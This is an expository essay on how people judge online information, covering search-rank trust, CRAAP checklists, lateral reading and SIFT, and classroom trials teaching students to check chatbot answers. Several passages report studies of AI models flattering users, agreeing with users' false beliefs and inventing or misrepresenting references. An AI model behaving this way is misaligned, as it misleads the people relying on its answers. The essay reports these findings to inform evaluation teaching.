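People who search see a ranked list of results before they see any page's design. They mostly click the top result, which could be because it is the best or because it is at the top. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) tested which in *In Google we trust* by secretly changing the order of Google's results while tracking students' eye movements. The students chose links higher on the page even when their descriptions were less relevant to the question.

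Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, give details of what appears to be the same experiment. They gave 22 Cornell students ten questions each to answer, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. One group saw Google's results in their normal order, one saw the first two results swapped, and one saw the whole page in reverse order. Other people judged how relevant the descriptions of the results were.

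The click counts from the normal and swapped groups show how much a link's position affected students' choices. On 64 results pages, the judges preferred the first description to the second. Students clicked only the first link on 34 of these pages and only the second on two. On 56 pages the judges preferred the second description, but students still clicked only the first link on 15 and only the second on nine. A better description helped the second link a good deal, but not enough to overcome its position. An earlier round of the study had shown that people look at the first two descriptions about equally often, so the students hadn't just overlooked the second one. Each group had only a few students, so the exact proportions mean little.

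The students who saw the results in reverse looked at more descriptions, and the average position of the links they clicked moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. But Pan and colleagues report that these students were still less successful at finding answers. When the researchers asked afterward, none of the students had suspected tampering. They had noticed that the results were poor and worked harder on the same list, much as the STAIRS lawyers had kept searching with the same tool.

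Schultheiß and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students and got partly different results. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, they found that a result's position still had more influence than its relevance on where students looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Google's best result received about 80% of first clicks when it was in its normal place, about 55% in second place, and about half at the bottom of the page. Students spent 37.6 seconds on a page with the results reversed, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one.

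This may mean that people have become more discerning, but most of these students were taking courses in library and information science or related subjects. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves, after making their choices. The researchers consider this better than using outside judges, but it could have exaggerated the role of relevance if students gave high ratings to whatever they had just clicked.

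A search result's position could matter because people look at the top of the list first or because they believe the search engine has put the best page there. Glick and Seabright analyzed how rank affects clicks and found that both happen, but the second matters more. In their account, people rely on the search engine's reputation instead of each website's.

According to ACRLog's *In Google They Trust*, Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues surveyed 1,060 first-year students at the University of Illinois at Chicago for *Trust Online* (2010), then studied 102 of them more closely. More than a quarter of the 102 said they had picked a site because the search engine listed it first. About a tenth mentioned an author or an author's credentials while they worked, but none of them checked those credentials.

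Relying on search rank is often sensible, since a search engine compares far more pages than a person can. But a high rank isn't evidence that someone has checked the facts, because search engines rank pages partly by popularity, and website owners pay specialists to move their pages up the list.

### Claimed and observed checking

The communication researchers Andrew Flanagin and Miriam Metzger compared what people say about checking information with what they do. According to Wobbrock and colleagues' summary of this work from 2000, even people who know how to verify information online rarely do so. This matters especially for students, who reported in Metzger, Flanagin and Zwarun's *College student web use, perceptions of information credibility, and verification behavior* that they relied very heavily on the web for both their studies and general information.

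In a 2007 study, Flanagin and Metzger asked people to rate the credibility of news, e-commerce, special-interest and personal websites. News sites got the highest ratings and personal sites the lowest. Design, depth and complexity explained the ratings better than familiarity with the organization behind the site, which agrees with the Stanford comments. The researchers also recorded how much participants verified the information, and found that people who claimed to verify more tended to verify less.

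The two measures cover slightly different things, since a person may honestly report checking medical advice at home and still not bother to check a website that a researcher has assigned. Even so, a negative relationship is worse than a weak one. If people's claims about checking were merely imprecise, a large enough survey could still show who checks more, but here it would have picked out the people who checked less.

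### Which cues remain in a chatbot's answer

Most of the cues that people used on the web are little or no help in judging a chatbot's answer. On the web, a sloppy page was at least weak evidence of a careless author. A chatbot's design reflects the company that built it, and it doesn't help people tell one answer from another because true and invented statements appear in the same typeface and the same tidy window.

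Chatbots mostly remove rank as a cue because they give one answer instead of a list, but there is no reason to expect people to lose the trust they placed in highly ranked results. Students using Google could see the second result as well as the first, and some chose the second when it was clearly better. A chatbot user has no second answer to compare unless they ask for one or open another tool.

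People see the chatbot's brand instead of a website's. They once used a search engine's reputation to choose a site, but the page they reached had its own name, such as the Mayo Clinic's. A chatbot answers questions about recipes, election rules and drug doses under one name, although its accuracy varies widely between subjects. The health experts, who relied on reputation more than on anything else, would lose their main cue.

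A chatbot's answer also has no named author whose qualifications a reader could look up. This matters less to most users than it might seem, since Hargittai's students rarely mentioned authors. Site addresses are more useful. An address ending in .gov means that a US government body runs the site, whereas anyone can register one ending in .org. Librarians taught checklists based on features like these. A chatbot's answer shows an address only when it links to its sources, and a link doesn't prove that the source supports the answer.

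That leaves the text itself: how long it is, how well it reads, how friendly it sounds and how sure of itself it seems.

### Length, fluency and tone

People take length as a sign of quality. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people judged how likely it was that a language model had answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions correctly. They overestimated its accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A long, detailed article on a website meant that somebody had put effort into writing it, but a chatbot can produce a long answer as easily as a short one, whether or not the answer is correct.

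The effect of fluency is harder to isolate, but people struggle to pick out bad answers among well-written ones. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and a language model the rest, and physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they would probably follow the advice. The study didn't vary writing quality separately, so the answers' completeness or reassuring tone may have influenced participants as much as fluency did. Newer models make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to recognize.

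The effects of an agreeable tone are clearer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants discussed or read about conflicts with other people and received replies that either flattered them or didn't. Those who got flattering replies became surer that they were right, rated the replies as better and trusted the AI more. Such conflicts have no answer that people can look up, so this isn't direct evidence of how they judge factual answers. But it shows that people trust a system more for agreeing with them, though agreement is very weak evidence that an answer is right.

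A warm tone may even go along with more errors. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to write more warmly, then tested them on tasks including factual and medical questions. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. The researchers made these models warmer on purpose, and companies can presumably make a model friendly without adding so many errors. But a user who assumed that the warmer of two such models was more careful would have chosen the less accurate one.

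## Checklists and lateral reading: two ways librarians and teachers taught evaluation

People judged websites by whatever was easiest to see, so librarians gave students checklists of better things to look for. The best known is the CRAAP test, which librarians at California State University, Chico, introduced in 2004. The letters stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The 2010 version has 25 questions under these headings, such as who wrote the page, whether its links work and whether it has spelling mistakes. Students answer the questions about a source and then decide whether to use it.

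### A misleading site that passes the test

In the mid-2010s, a polished website called minimumwage.com published research and commentary on minimum-wage laws. A student who applied the CRAAP test to it in late 2014 would have found roughly the following.

| Heading | What the site offered |
|---|---|
| Currency | An article dated October 2014 |
| Relevance | A whole website about the minimum wage |
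| Authority | An "About" page naming the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organization |
| Accuracy | Links to scholarly reports and news articles |
| Purpose | To study public policy on employment, according to the institute |

All of this looks good, but it leaves out that the institute was a front for Berman and Co., a Washington public relations firm that worked for the food and beverage industry, which opposed raising the minimum wage. The New York Times reported the connection in 2014, so anyone could have found it with a search. Researchers at Stanford later asked 197 undergraduates whether the site was reliable and let them look anywhere on the web. Only 5% identified Berman and Co. Several gave reasons that could have come from a checklist: the site was recent, its researchers came from major universities, and the institute was a nonprofit with a .org address.

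The CRAAP test does include questions about who sponsors a source and whether the reader can verify the information elsewhere. A student who took those two questions to a search engine would have discovered Berman and Co. But the test doesn't tell students to leave the page, and this page had an answer to almost every question, written by people who wanted readers to trust it. The test also doesn't indicate which of its 25 questions matter most, so a student may spend as long checking whether the links work as finding out who funds the site.

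Some evidence suggests that this happens with other material too. Şencan and Soydal (2025), in *Fact-checking behaviors of undergraduate students*, describe a study by Herrero-Diz and colleagues in which 188 communication and education students used the CRAAP test to score online news. The students gave the false stories higher scores than the true ones.

### The argument over checklists

The librarian Marc Meola had objected to checklists as early as 2004, in his article "Chucking the Checklist". He argued that they encourage mechanical evaluation when students need to learn judgment. He wanted librarians to teach students to evaluate a website using information from outside it. Students could start from sources that editors or expert reviewers had vetted, compare a site with others on the same subject, and look for independent confirmation of its facts.

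Checklists can reasonably be defended as suited to beginners and scholarly sources. A student who has never wondered who wrote a web page learns from the list that authorship matters. In terms of prominence-interpretation theory, the list makes some features more prominent and gives the student a way to interpret them. A scholarly article displays most of what the list covers: the authors, where they work, the date and the references. Someone choosing between five articles from a library database mostly needs to know which are recent and relevant. She would learn little from looking up who funds each journal.

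But students use many other kinds of source. Laflen (2026), in *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to use a free AI résumé builder, on which there is little or no academic research. (The chapter's title states the view she rejects.) She adds that students who learn to recognize good sources by their scholarly features are easily deceived by sources that imitate those features. So the defense is sound for library databases, where someone has already removed most of the imitations, but much weaker for the open web.

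Official guidance moved away from fixed criteria during the same period. In 2000, the Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), the professional body for American academic librarians, adopted a set of Information Literacy Competency Standards. They list skills that an information-literate student should have, including comparing sources to judge their reliability, accuracy, authority, timeliness and bias, which are close to the CRAAP headings. The association replaced them with its Framework for Information Literacy, published in 2015. One of the Framework's six broad ideas is that authority is "constructed and contextual", meaning that communities decide whom to treat as an authority and that the right authority depends on the question. For example, a pediatrician is an authority on a child's fever but not necessarily on school policy.

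By design, the Framework has no list of required outcomes. This lets librarians adapt it to their students, but makes it harder to test whether students have learned what it describes.

### What library instruction measured

Librarians had been testing their teaching long before this, though seldom by watching what students did. A 2006 meta-analysis by Koufogiannakis and Wiebe, which grew out of a review of 55 studies of undergraduate instruction, found that traditional teaching worked better than none and that computer-based teaching worked about as well as traditional teaching. The review covered cognitive outcomes, meaning changes in what students knew. In 2017, Weightman and colleagues reviewed studies that compared face-to-face, online and blended teaching. Those studies measured students' skills, usually with a test, and their views of the course. The two reviews are good evidence that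 library classes teach people something, but they can't show whether those people later checked sources when they weren't being graded.

Research on misinformation has a similar gap. *Measuring what matters*, a paper on how to test students' evaluation of sources, points out that many well-known experiments ask people to rate headlines or screenshots. Participants can't look up the source from a screenshot, so they can only judge its content. In one experiment, the researchers wrote fictional tweets to represent manipulation techniques. Their example of "polarization" was a headline about left-wing extremist groups harming the world economy, and participants scored well if they rated it unreliable. But *Foreign Policy*, a respected magazine, had run a similar headline about far-right extremism. Someone who learned to reject headlines like that would score better on the fictional tweets but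 would also reject some good reporting.

### What fact-checkers did differently

For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) studied what skilled evaluators do by watching 45 people work online and think aloud. Ten were historians with doctorates, ten were professional fact-checkers at news and political fact-checking organizations, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford. The researchers expected the historians to be good at evaluation because they judge the origins of documents for a living.

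In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members and published the leading journal in its field. The American College of Pediatricians had split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, and had an estimated 200 to 500 members. Its site had an official-looking logo and the motto "Best for Children". Participants had up to five minutes for each site. The researchers gave two points for a correct and specific description of an organization, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one.

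| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the College (of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for the Academy (of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both organizations reliable, and most students preferred the College.

The fact-checkers succeeded by leaving the site almost at once. One of them spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing its name into Google. He read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper stories and reports about the group, and returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading because the reader moves across to new browser tabs. Most of the historians and students read vertically, going down the page to look for signs of quality. The fact-checkers also read through the search results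 before choosing one, which the researchers call click restraint. Students usually click the top link.

The researchers told participants at the start of every task that they could open new tabs and go to other sites, so the students who stayed on the page didn't do so because they thought they had to. According to Stanford News (2017), some historians and students did read laterally but searched badly, for example by leaving out the quotation marks when they looked for an exact phrase.

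The American College of Pediatricians (2023) objected that fact-checkers often looked the group up online before reading its whole statement. This is a fair description of lateral reading, and it points to a limit of the method. A background check shows who is speaking and what others think of them, but it can't show that a particular argument is wrong. An unpopular group may be right, and if newspapers and Wikipedia are mistaken about it, the reader will be misled too. The scores also depend on what Wineburg and McGrew accepted as a correct description.

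Still, most of the students didn't know that the College had critics, or that one organization was more than a hundred times the size of the other. A pediatrician who knows the research on bullying may do better by reading the article closely, but most readers can't evaluate the research themselves. For them, an organization's reputation is usually a better guide than its logo.

The study probably exaggerates how much better lateral reading is in general. The researchers chose tasks where it mattered who was behind the information, and fact-checkers do this work every day. The fact-checkers may also have known more than the others about political organizations, though they looked the College up rather than relying on memory.

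### The same site with SIFT

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, turned habits like these into four steps called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. An earlier version had similar "moves", plus advice to start again if a search found nothing useful and to check anything that provoked a strong emotion.

Suppose a student lands on minimumwage.com. She stops and asks whether she knows who runs it, and she doesn't. To investigate, she searches for the Employment Policies Institute, perhaps adding the word "Wikipedia", and learns about Berman and Co. If she only wanted a trustworthy source for an essay, she can leave the site now. If she wants to know what happens when a government raises the minimum wage, she looks for better coverage, such as a report by the Congressional Budget Office. If the site quotes a study she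 wants to use, she traces the quote to the study itself and compares the study with the site's description.

SIFT uses much the same criteria as the CRAAP test, since finding out about Berman and Co. means checking authority and purpose. But with SIFT the answers come from people who don't run the site, and the question most likely to settle the matter comes near the beginning. SIFT is also short enough to remember. A student who uses it still has to understand the significance of what she finds, though. In the classroom data from *Measuring what matters*, some students discovered that a climate website received money from large companies such as Exxon Mobil and took this as a sign of credibility.

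### Can students learn it?

Researchers in several countries have tried to teach lateral reading. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues tested a course based on Caulfield's moves at a large public university in the northeastern United States (*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, 2021). Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues worked with government classes in an urban school district (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2021). Şencan and Soydal taught fact-checking to two cohorts of information management students at Hacettepe University in Turkey, in 2018 and 2019.

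| | Brodsky and colleagues | Wineburg and colleagues | Şencan and Soydal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students taught | 136 in college | 271 in high school | 20 in 2018, 16 in 2019 |
| Compared with | 94 students of the same instructors | 228 students in regular classes | Their own earlier scores |
| Teaching | Six class sessions and three homework assignments | Six lessons of about an hour | 3 hours in 2018, 6 hours in 2019 |
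| Result | Full marks on 1.07 of 4 problems, against 0.03 for controls | Scores doubled, to half of the possible points | Median score out of 10 rose from 6 to 6.5 in 2018 and from 3.5 to 6.5 in 2019 |
| Last test | About two weeks after the last lesson | End of the semester | After the training |

Brodsky and colleagues provide the most detail. Before and after the course, students rated how much they trusted four pieces of online content, such as a photograph or a news article, and explained why. They received full marks for an item only if they had looked beyond the content and reached the right conclusion. Some of the content was accurate, so a student who distrusted everything would not have scored well.

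Before the course, 7% of all the students got full marks on at least one problem. Afterward, 61% of those who had taken it did. The statistical model adjusts for homework, which only the taught students had, so its odds ratios describe a taught student who did none of it. Such a student had 5.7 times the control group's odds of a higher score (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 13.7). For full marks the ratio is 36, but the interval runs from 7 to 185 because hardly any controls got full marks. Each assignment attempted was associated with a further rise of about 60% in the odds of a higher score, though diligent students may have done better anyway. The groups' average scores differed by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a few weeks of teaching.

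The absolute scores were much less impressive. The average student who took the course read laterally and reached the right conclusion on about one problem in four, and 39% never did. Students got full marks most often (44%) on the problems labeled "fake news" and least often (14%) when they had to look into the source behind a claim, as with a video about coal from the National Mining Association. It may be easier to find an article about a dubious story than to work out whose interests a claim serves, as students had to do with minimumwage.com.

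Brodsky and colleagues also asked students how often they checked information for school with another source, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "constantly". Students who took the course averaged 3.82 before it and 3.81 after. If the researchers had relied on this question, they would have concluded that the course had no effect. The students had already claimed to check often before the course, so their answers had little room to rise when they actually started checking. Students also answered 74% of questions about the media correctly before the course, but those who went on to read laterally had scored no higher than those who didn't.

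One weakness is that the researchers inferred what students did from their written explanations. A student who searched but didn't mention it would have scored too low, and students who had taken the course knew that searching was worth mentioning. The researchers also didn't assign students to classes at random.

Wineburg and colleagues had the largest control group of the three. Andrews (2022) says in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, Stanford's account of the study, that the students did twice as well as before but still earned only half of the points. The total score combines several skills. One task required finding out that fossil fuel companies sponsored a website about climate change, which takes lateral reading. Others tested whether students recognized an advertiser's conflict of interest or preferred a well-referenced Wikipedia entry to a personal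 page with a .edu address. A higher total may therefore mean that students knew better rules, that they left the page more often, or both.

The lessons had already been tried with 441 students at another school. Wineburg and colleagues concluded from that trial that they should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and gave more of the time to lateral reading. In one of the revised lessons, the teacher first demonstrates vertical reading on the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which looks suspicious because it has a .com address, a plain design and prominent requests for money. The students then read laterally and learn that it is a highly regarded charity. They also read laterally about a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a physician with more than 280,000 followers, and learn that American regulators had repeatedly warned his company about illegal health claims. The charity is the more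 unusual example, because teachers more often warn students about believing bad sources than about rejecting good ones.

Şencan and Soydal came closest to measuring actual behavior by recording students' screens as they tried to verify two news stories before the training and two after it. The 2018 group had three hours of training and barely improved. The 2019 group had six hours and improved by a statistically significant three points out of ten. The number of students in that group who searched at all rose from 9 to 14 of 16 for the first story and from 11 to 13 for the second.

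The groups started at different levels, so their results don't show that six hours of training work and three don't. The 2018 students had already taken a course in information literacy, and they scored nearly as high before the training as the 2019 students did after it. The 2019 students were taking that same course alongside the training, so the library-style course may have produced much of the improvement. The researchers had control groups but didn't include them in this analysis, so we can't separate the effect of the course from that of the training. The score also measured whether students searched for the right things, not whether they reached the right verdict.

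The recordings do show how a check can fail after a student has decided to make one. One story reported health research and named the scientist and the journal. The best check was to look for the study, but about 80% of students who searched used the headline, and only about half searched for the journal. Turkish news sites often republish agency stories with few changes, so searching for the headline tends to bring up copies of the same story, which a student may mistake for independent confirmation. The STAIRS lawyers had a similar problem when they tested one search by running others much like it.

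Younger students seem able to learn lateral reading too. Digital Inquiry Group's *Middle School Students Are Smarter Online Readers* describes a study in which students became more likely to leave an unfamiliar site and look it up, but also kept using novice strategies.

### Prompted and unprompted checking

In all of these trials, the test itself gave students a reason to be suspicious. Brodsky and colleagues didn't tell students to search, but they asked how much students trusted each item and labeled some of the problems "fake news". Şencan and Soydal told students to verify the stories. The trials therefore measured whether students verified information after being prompted to doubt it. None measured how much of the gain would have appeared without prompting.

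Prompting alone wasn't enough, however. *Measuring what matters* reports the answers of 109 students whose biology teacher gave five one-hour lessons over a school year. For the question about the climate website, students were told to use any online resources, including new searches. Before the lessons, 7% of the answers showed an attempt at lateral reading, and afterward 61% did. This analysis had no control group, but a change of that size is unlikely to be due to students getting a few months older. The lessons seem to have taught students how to check a site once they had been told to, though about two in five still didn't leave it.

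Evidence about how long the effect lasts is also thin. The three main trials ran their last tests no later than the end of the semester, and Brodsky and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether students keep the skill and use it outside class. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, a larger study by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, did include a delayed test, but only 994 of its 2,278 middle and high school students took it. The classes that found time for another test may also have been the keenest ones. Even a delayed test can only show that students remember how to check, not that they do it when they read the news at home.

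### Checking a chatbot's answer

Both methods were designed for published pages, so they need changes before they work on a chatbot's answer. Laflen asked Google's Gemini for a paper, with real sources, arguing that buildings should no longer have stairs. Gemini produced a tidy essay with three references.

The CRAAP test would not have exposed the essay's problems. The essay seemed current because its references were from 2021 and 2023, and it was relevant, well organized and written for the purpose Laflen had given it. For authority, it cited the World Health Organization, the National Safety Council and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But only the World Health Organization's report existed as cited, and that report doesn't call for eliminating stairs. Reading the essay closely would not have revealed either problem. Newer models invent fewer references, but Laflen points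 out that a chatbot can still misrepresent a real one.

SIFT does better, though investigating the source, one of its most useful steps, no longer helps much. It leads only to Gemini, whose reputation is little help in judging this particular essay. Finding better coverage and tracing claims still work. A reader who looked for the three references would have discovered the problem in a few minutes.

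Brandeis Library's 2023 guide, *Generative AI and Critical Evaluation*, makes the same adjustment. Students ask who can confirm the information instead of who is behind it. They break the chatbot's answer into specific claims. For each claim, they search outside the chatbot, consider their own assumptions and those in the answer, and decide what is true, misleading or false.

Each claim in a chatbot's answer needs its own search. In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) describe a chatbot's answer about the Battle of Lexington, the first battle of the American Revolution. The chatbot said that an unknown British soldier had fired first and that two or three British soldiers had died. In fact, nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldiers died. Finding one of these errors wouldn't correct the other. Wineburg and Ziv use the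 example to criticize the common advice to check whatever "sounds fishy". Neither claim sounds fishy to someone still learning the history, and students usually ask because they don't know.

Checking claims separately takes much longer. The fact-checker who looked up the American College of Pediatricians needed less than a minute and a half, and what he learned applied to everything on its website. Suppose that a chatbot's answer contains ten factual claims and that each takes a minute and a half to look up. Checking them all takes 15 minutes. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is

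1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. But 19 out of 20 searches will find nothing wrong, which is a good way to teach people to stop searching. In practice, users have to choose which claims to check, and SIFT has no step for that. They could start with the claims that would do most harm if they were wrong, and with the kinds that this chatbot often gets wrong, if they know what those are.

They also have to be careful where they look. A search engine may put another AI answer above its results, and if that answer draws on the same web page as the chatbot, their agreement adds very little evidence. Asking the chatbot for a better answer may be worth doing, but it isn't verification. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes Caulfield's suggestion of asking a chatbot to weigh the evidence for and against a claim. This often brings out disagreements among experts that a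 simple question would not.

Laflen's students tried lateral reading on ChatGPT's definitions for a glossary about electronic waste. Each student compared one definition with three to five others from the web. All but a few of ChatGPT's definitions were accurate. One student had asked about "end of use", when an owner stops using a device, and found that ChatGPT's definition fitted "end of life" better. She had known neither term and hadn't noticed anything wrong until she compared sources. So the method can catch an error on an unfamiliar subject, but each student was checking a single term for a class assignment. Few people would consult several sources for each term in an ordinary answer.

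### The lessons now on offer

Librarians haven't settled on one method for AI. Yang and Lackie (2026), in *Teaching Students to Doubt the Machine*, surveyed 80 library web pages on AI literacy and evaluation. They list the CRAAP test, SIFT and lateral reading alongside other methods such as ROBOT and CCOW.

Several ready-made lessons teach lateral reading for chatbots. Digital Inquiry Group, which continues the Stanford group's work, offers *AI Chatbot Claims*, in which students learn how chatbots produce information and then investigate a chatbot's claims. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, a 60-minute lesson from Stanford, also covers how to prompt for better answers. In lilyPD's *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026), students list the similarities and differences among four sources and write their own answer in three or four sentences.

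No published trial seems to have tested whether any of these lessons leads students to check more chatbot answers or catch more errors. The trials of lateral reading make this plausible, since both kinds of checking involve opening a new tab. But most of those trials rewarded students largely for investigating who was behind a page, which doesn't carry over to chatbot answers. A Digital Inquiry Group pilot study, described by Wineburg and Ziv, did show a need for such lessons. Students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, and some praised it for being detailed and covering everything. The group is now experimenting with lessons that teach students to ask chatbots for sources and to prefer expert ones to Reddit threads and random blogs.

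The nearest experiments do not test whether teaching lateral reading helps people judge a chatbot's answers. Elsweiler (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 261 people used one of three interfaces. One was a chatbot that coached them in evaluating information instead of giving them answers, so the AI was teaching evaluation rather than being evaluated. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) examines how pupils use a chatbot's answers, but after a workshop on AI literacy rather than a course in lateral reading.

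## Training people in how AI tools fail

Someone who can read laterally still has to decide which of a chatbot's answers to look up. Training could help by explaining how the system works, for example that a chatbot composes its answers from patterns in text, and where it tends to fail, such as on the voting rules of small districts. It can also teach people what to do with an answer, such as checking the state's website before relying on a registration date.

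A person who knows how a chatbot composes text may be readier to doubt it in general. If she also knows where it fails, she can tell which answers to doubt, and a routine for checking is useful once she doubts one. Most courses teach all three, so their results rarely show which part worked. Older research gives little reason to rely on explanations alone, since Borgman's and Colaric's students did not clearly search better after reading how the system worked.

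### A short text about ChatGPT's limits

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read a short or long text about ChatGPT. The short version introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The long version also explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text, described its main limitations with screenshots of real errors, and gave tips for using it. Students spent an average of 0.9 minutes on the short version and 4.3 minutes on the long one.

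Everyone then worked through eight math puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a current ChatGPT model at the time. Four of the eight answers were wrong in ways a careful reader could have spotted. In one puzzle, four people were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but partway through its answer ChatGPT changed one of the ages to 6. Students could accept ChatGPT's answer, or reject it and pick from four others.

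| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right decisions to accept or reject | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The last row follows from the other two, because half of the answers were correct. The fall in overreliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in underreliance was (p = 0.025). Students who read about ChatGPT's limits rejected more answers, and most of the extra rejections were of correct answers. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its result also conflicts with an earlier study by Morrill and Noetel, cited by Puppart and Aru, in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

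Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the correct solution only 22 times. Taking longer also didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on the correct answers rejected more of them.

The students who read the long version said they were better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They did not report learning significantly more about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew that it makes mistakes. If so, they needed a way to tell which answers were mistaken, which the text didn't provide.

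### Two hours of practice with a chatbot

A workshop leaves more time for practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school with pupils aged 13 to 15. The instructors explained how language models generate text, why their answers can be incomplete or wrong, and why a fluent answer still needs scrutiny. The pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then worked in small groups on prompts, the questions or instructions users type into a chatbot. They predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

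Two days later, 116 pupils, of whom 76 had attended and 40 had not, worked on six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which the pupil could use or replace. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half of these prompts, so that the chatbot would probably give a generic or incomplete answer. The problems were on paper, so pupils could not paste the full text into the chatbot.

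| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (of 20) | 11.38 | 10.29 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for complete prompts, and the largest was in follow-up questions. The gain in final scores was about one point (p = 0.04), and both groups earned little more than half the points even with a chatbot's help.

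Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. In both groups, pupils were more likely to judge an answer correct when the prompt had been complete, and this difference was larger among those who had attended the workshop. Clerc and colleagues conclude that the workshop made pupils' judgments more accurate. However, the researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they could not compare each judgment with the answer the pupil had seen. They relied instead on separate tests showing that the incomplete prompts usually produced poor answers.

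The workshop may have helped pupils act on their doubts more than it helped them notice problems. Pupils who attended were somewhat better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, but the difference was not significant. When pupils in the control group replaced a complete prompt with their own, they scored 4.3 points lower than when they used it, while workshop pupils scored no lower. Workshop pupils who asked more follow-up questions after incomplete prompts also wrote better answers, but this was not true of the control group.

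The school timetable, not random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test. The two groups had given similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but nobody had measured their ability in science. A small existing difference between the groups could therefore explain the extra point on the final score, but it is less likely to explain a follow-up rate twice as high.

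Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded verification, meaning checking facts against outside sources, from both the workshop and the measurements. The pupils learned to question the same chatbot again. This works well when information is missing, because the pupil can supply it, but it is much less reliable when the chatbot has stated a false date, because the chatbot may repeat it.

Before the science problems, pupils also completed two self-report questionnaires. One asked about their views of AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and found its answers reliable, and the other asked how well they monitored their own thinking. Their answers had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01 and 0.04, respectively), and neither questionnaire reliably predicted how they used the chatbot. An earlier study by Abdelghani and colleagues, which also had pupils use ChatGPT for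 science problems, found that pupils with more critical views of AI tended to ask better questions, so the matter isn't settled.

The workshop barely changed pupils' answers to the AI questionnaire, so a teacher who judged it by that questionnaire would have missed the doubling in follow-up questions. Brodsky and colleagues' survey question similarly did not detect the effect of their course. Yet self-reports are a common way to evaluate this kind of teaching. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), for example, evaluates one-off workshops in three schools by changes in students' self-reported knowledge and confidence and in their responses to statements about topics such as bias and privacy.

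### Naming the answers that are likely to be wrong

Another approach is to tell people which answers the tool tends to get wrong, instead of giving them a general lesson. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone. A second group saw an AI's answers and read that it was 90% accurate. A third saw the same AI's answers with short descriptions of its weaknesses, such as a note that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

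The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. Each person labeled 30 items. Twenty were ordinary, and the AI got 19 of them right. The other ten, which appeared next to the descriptions, came from two difficult groups, such as reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The AI got two of five right in one group and one of five in the other. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73%, but participants had read that it was 90%.

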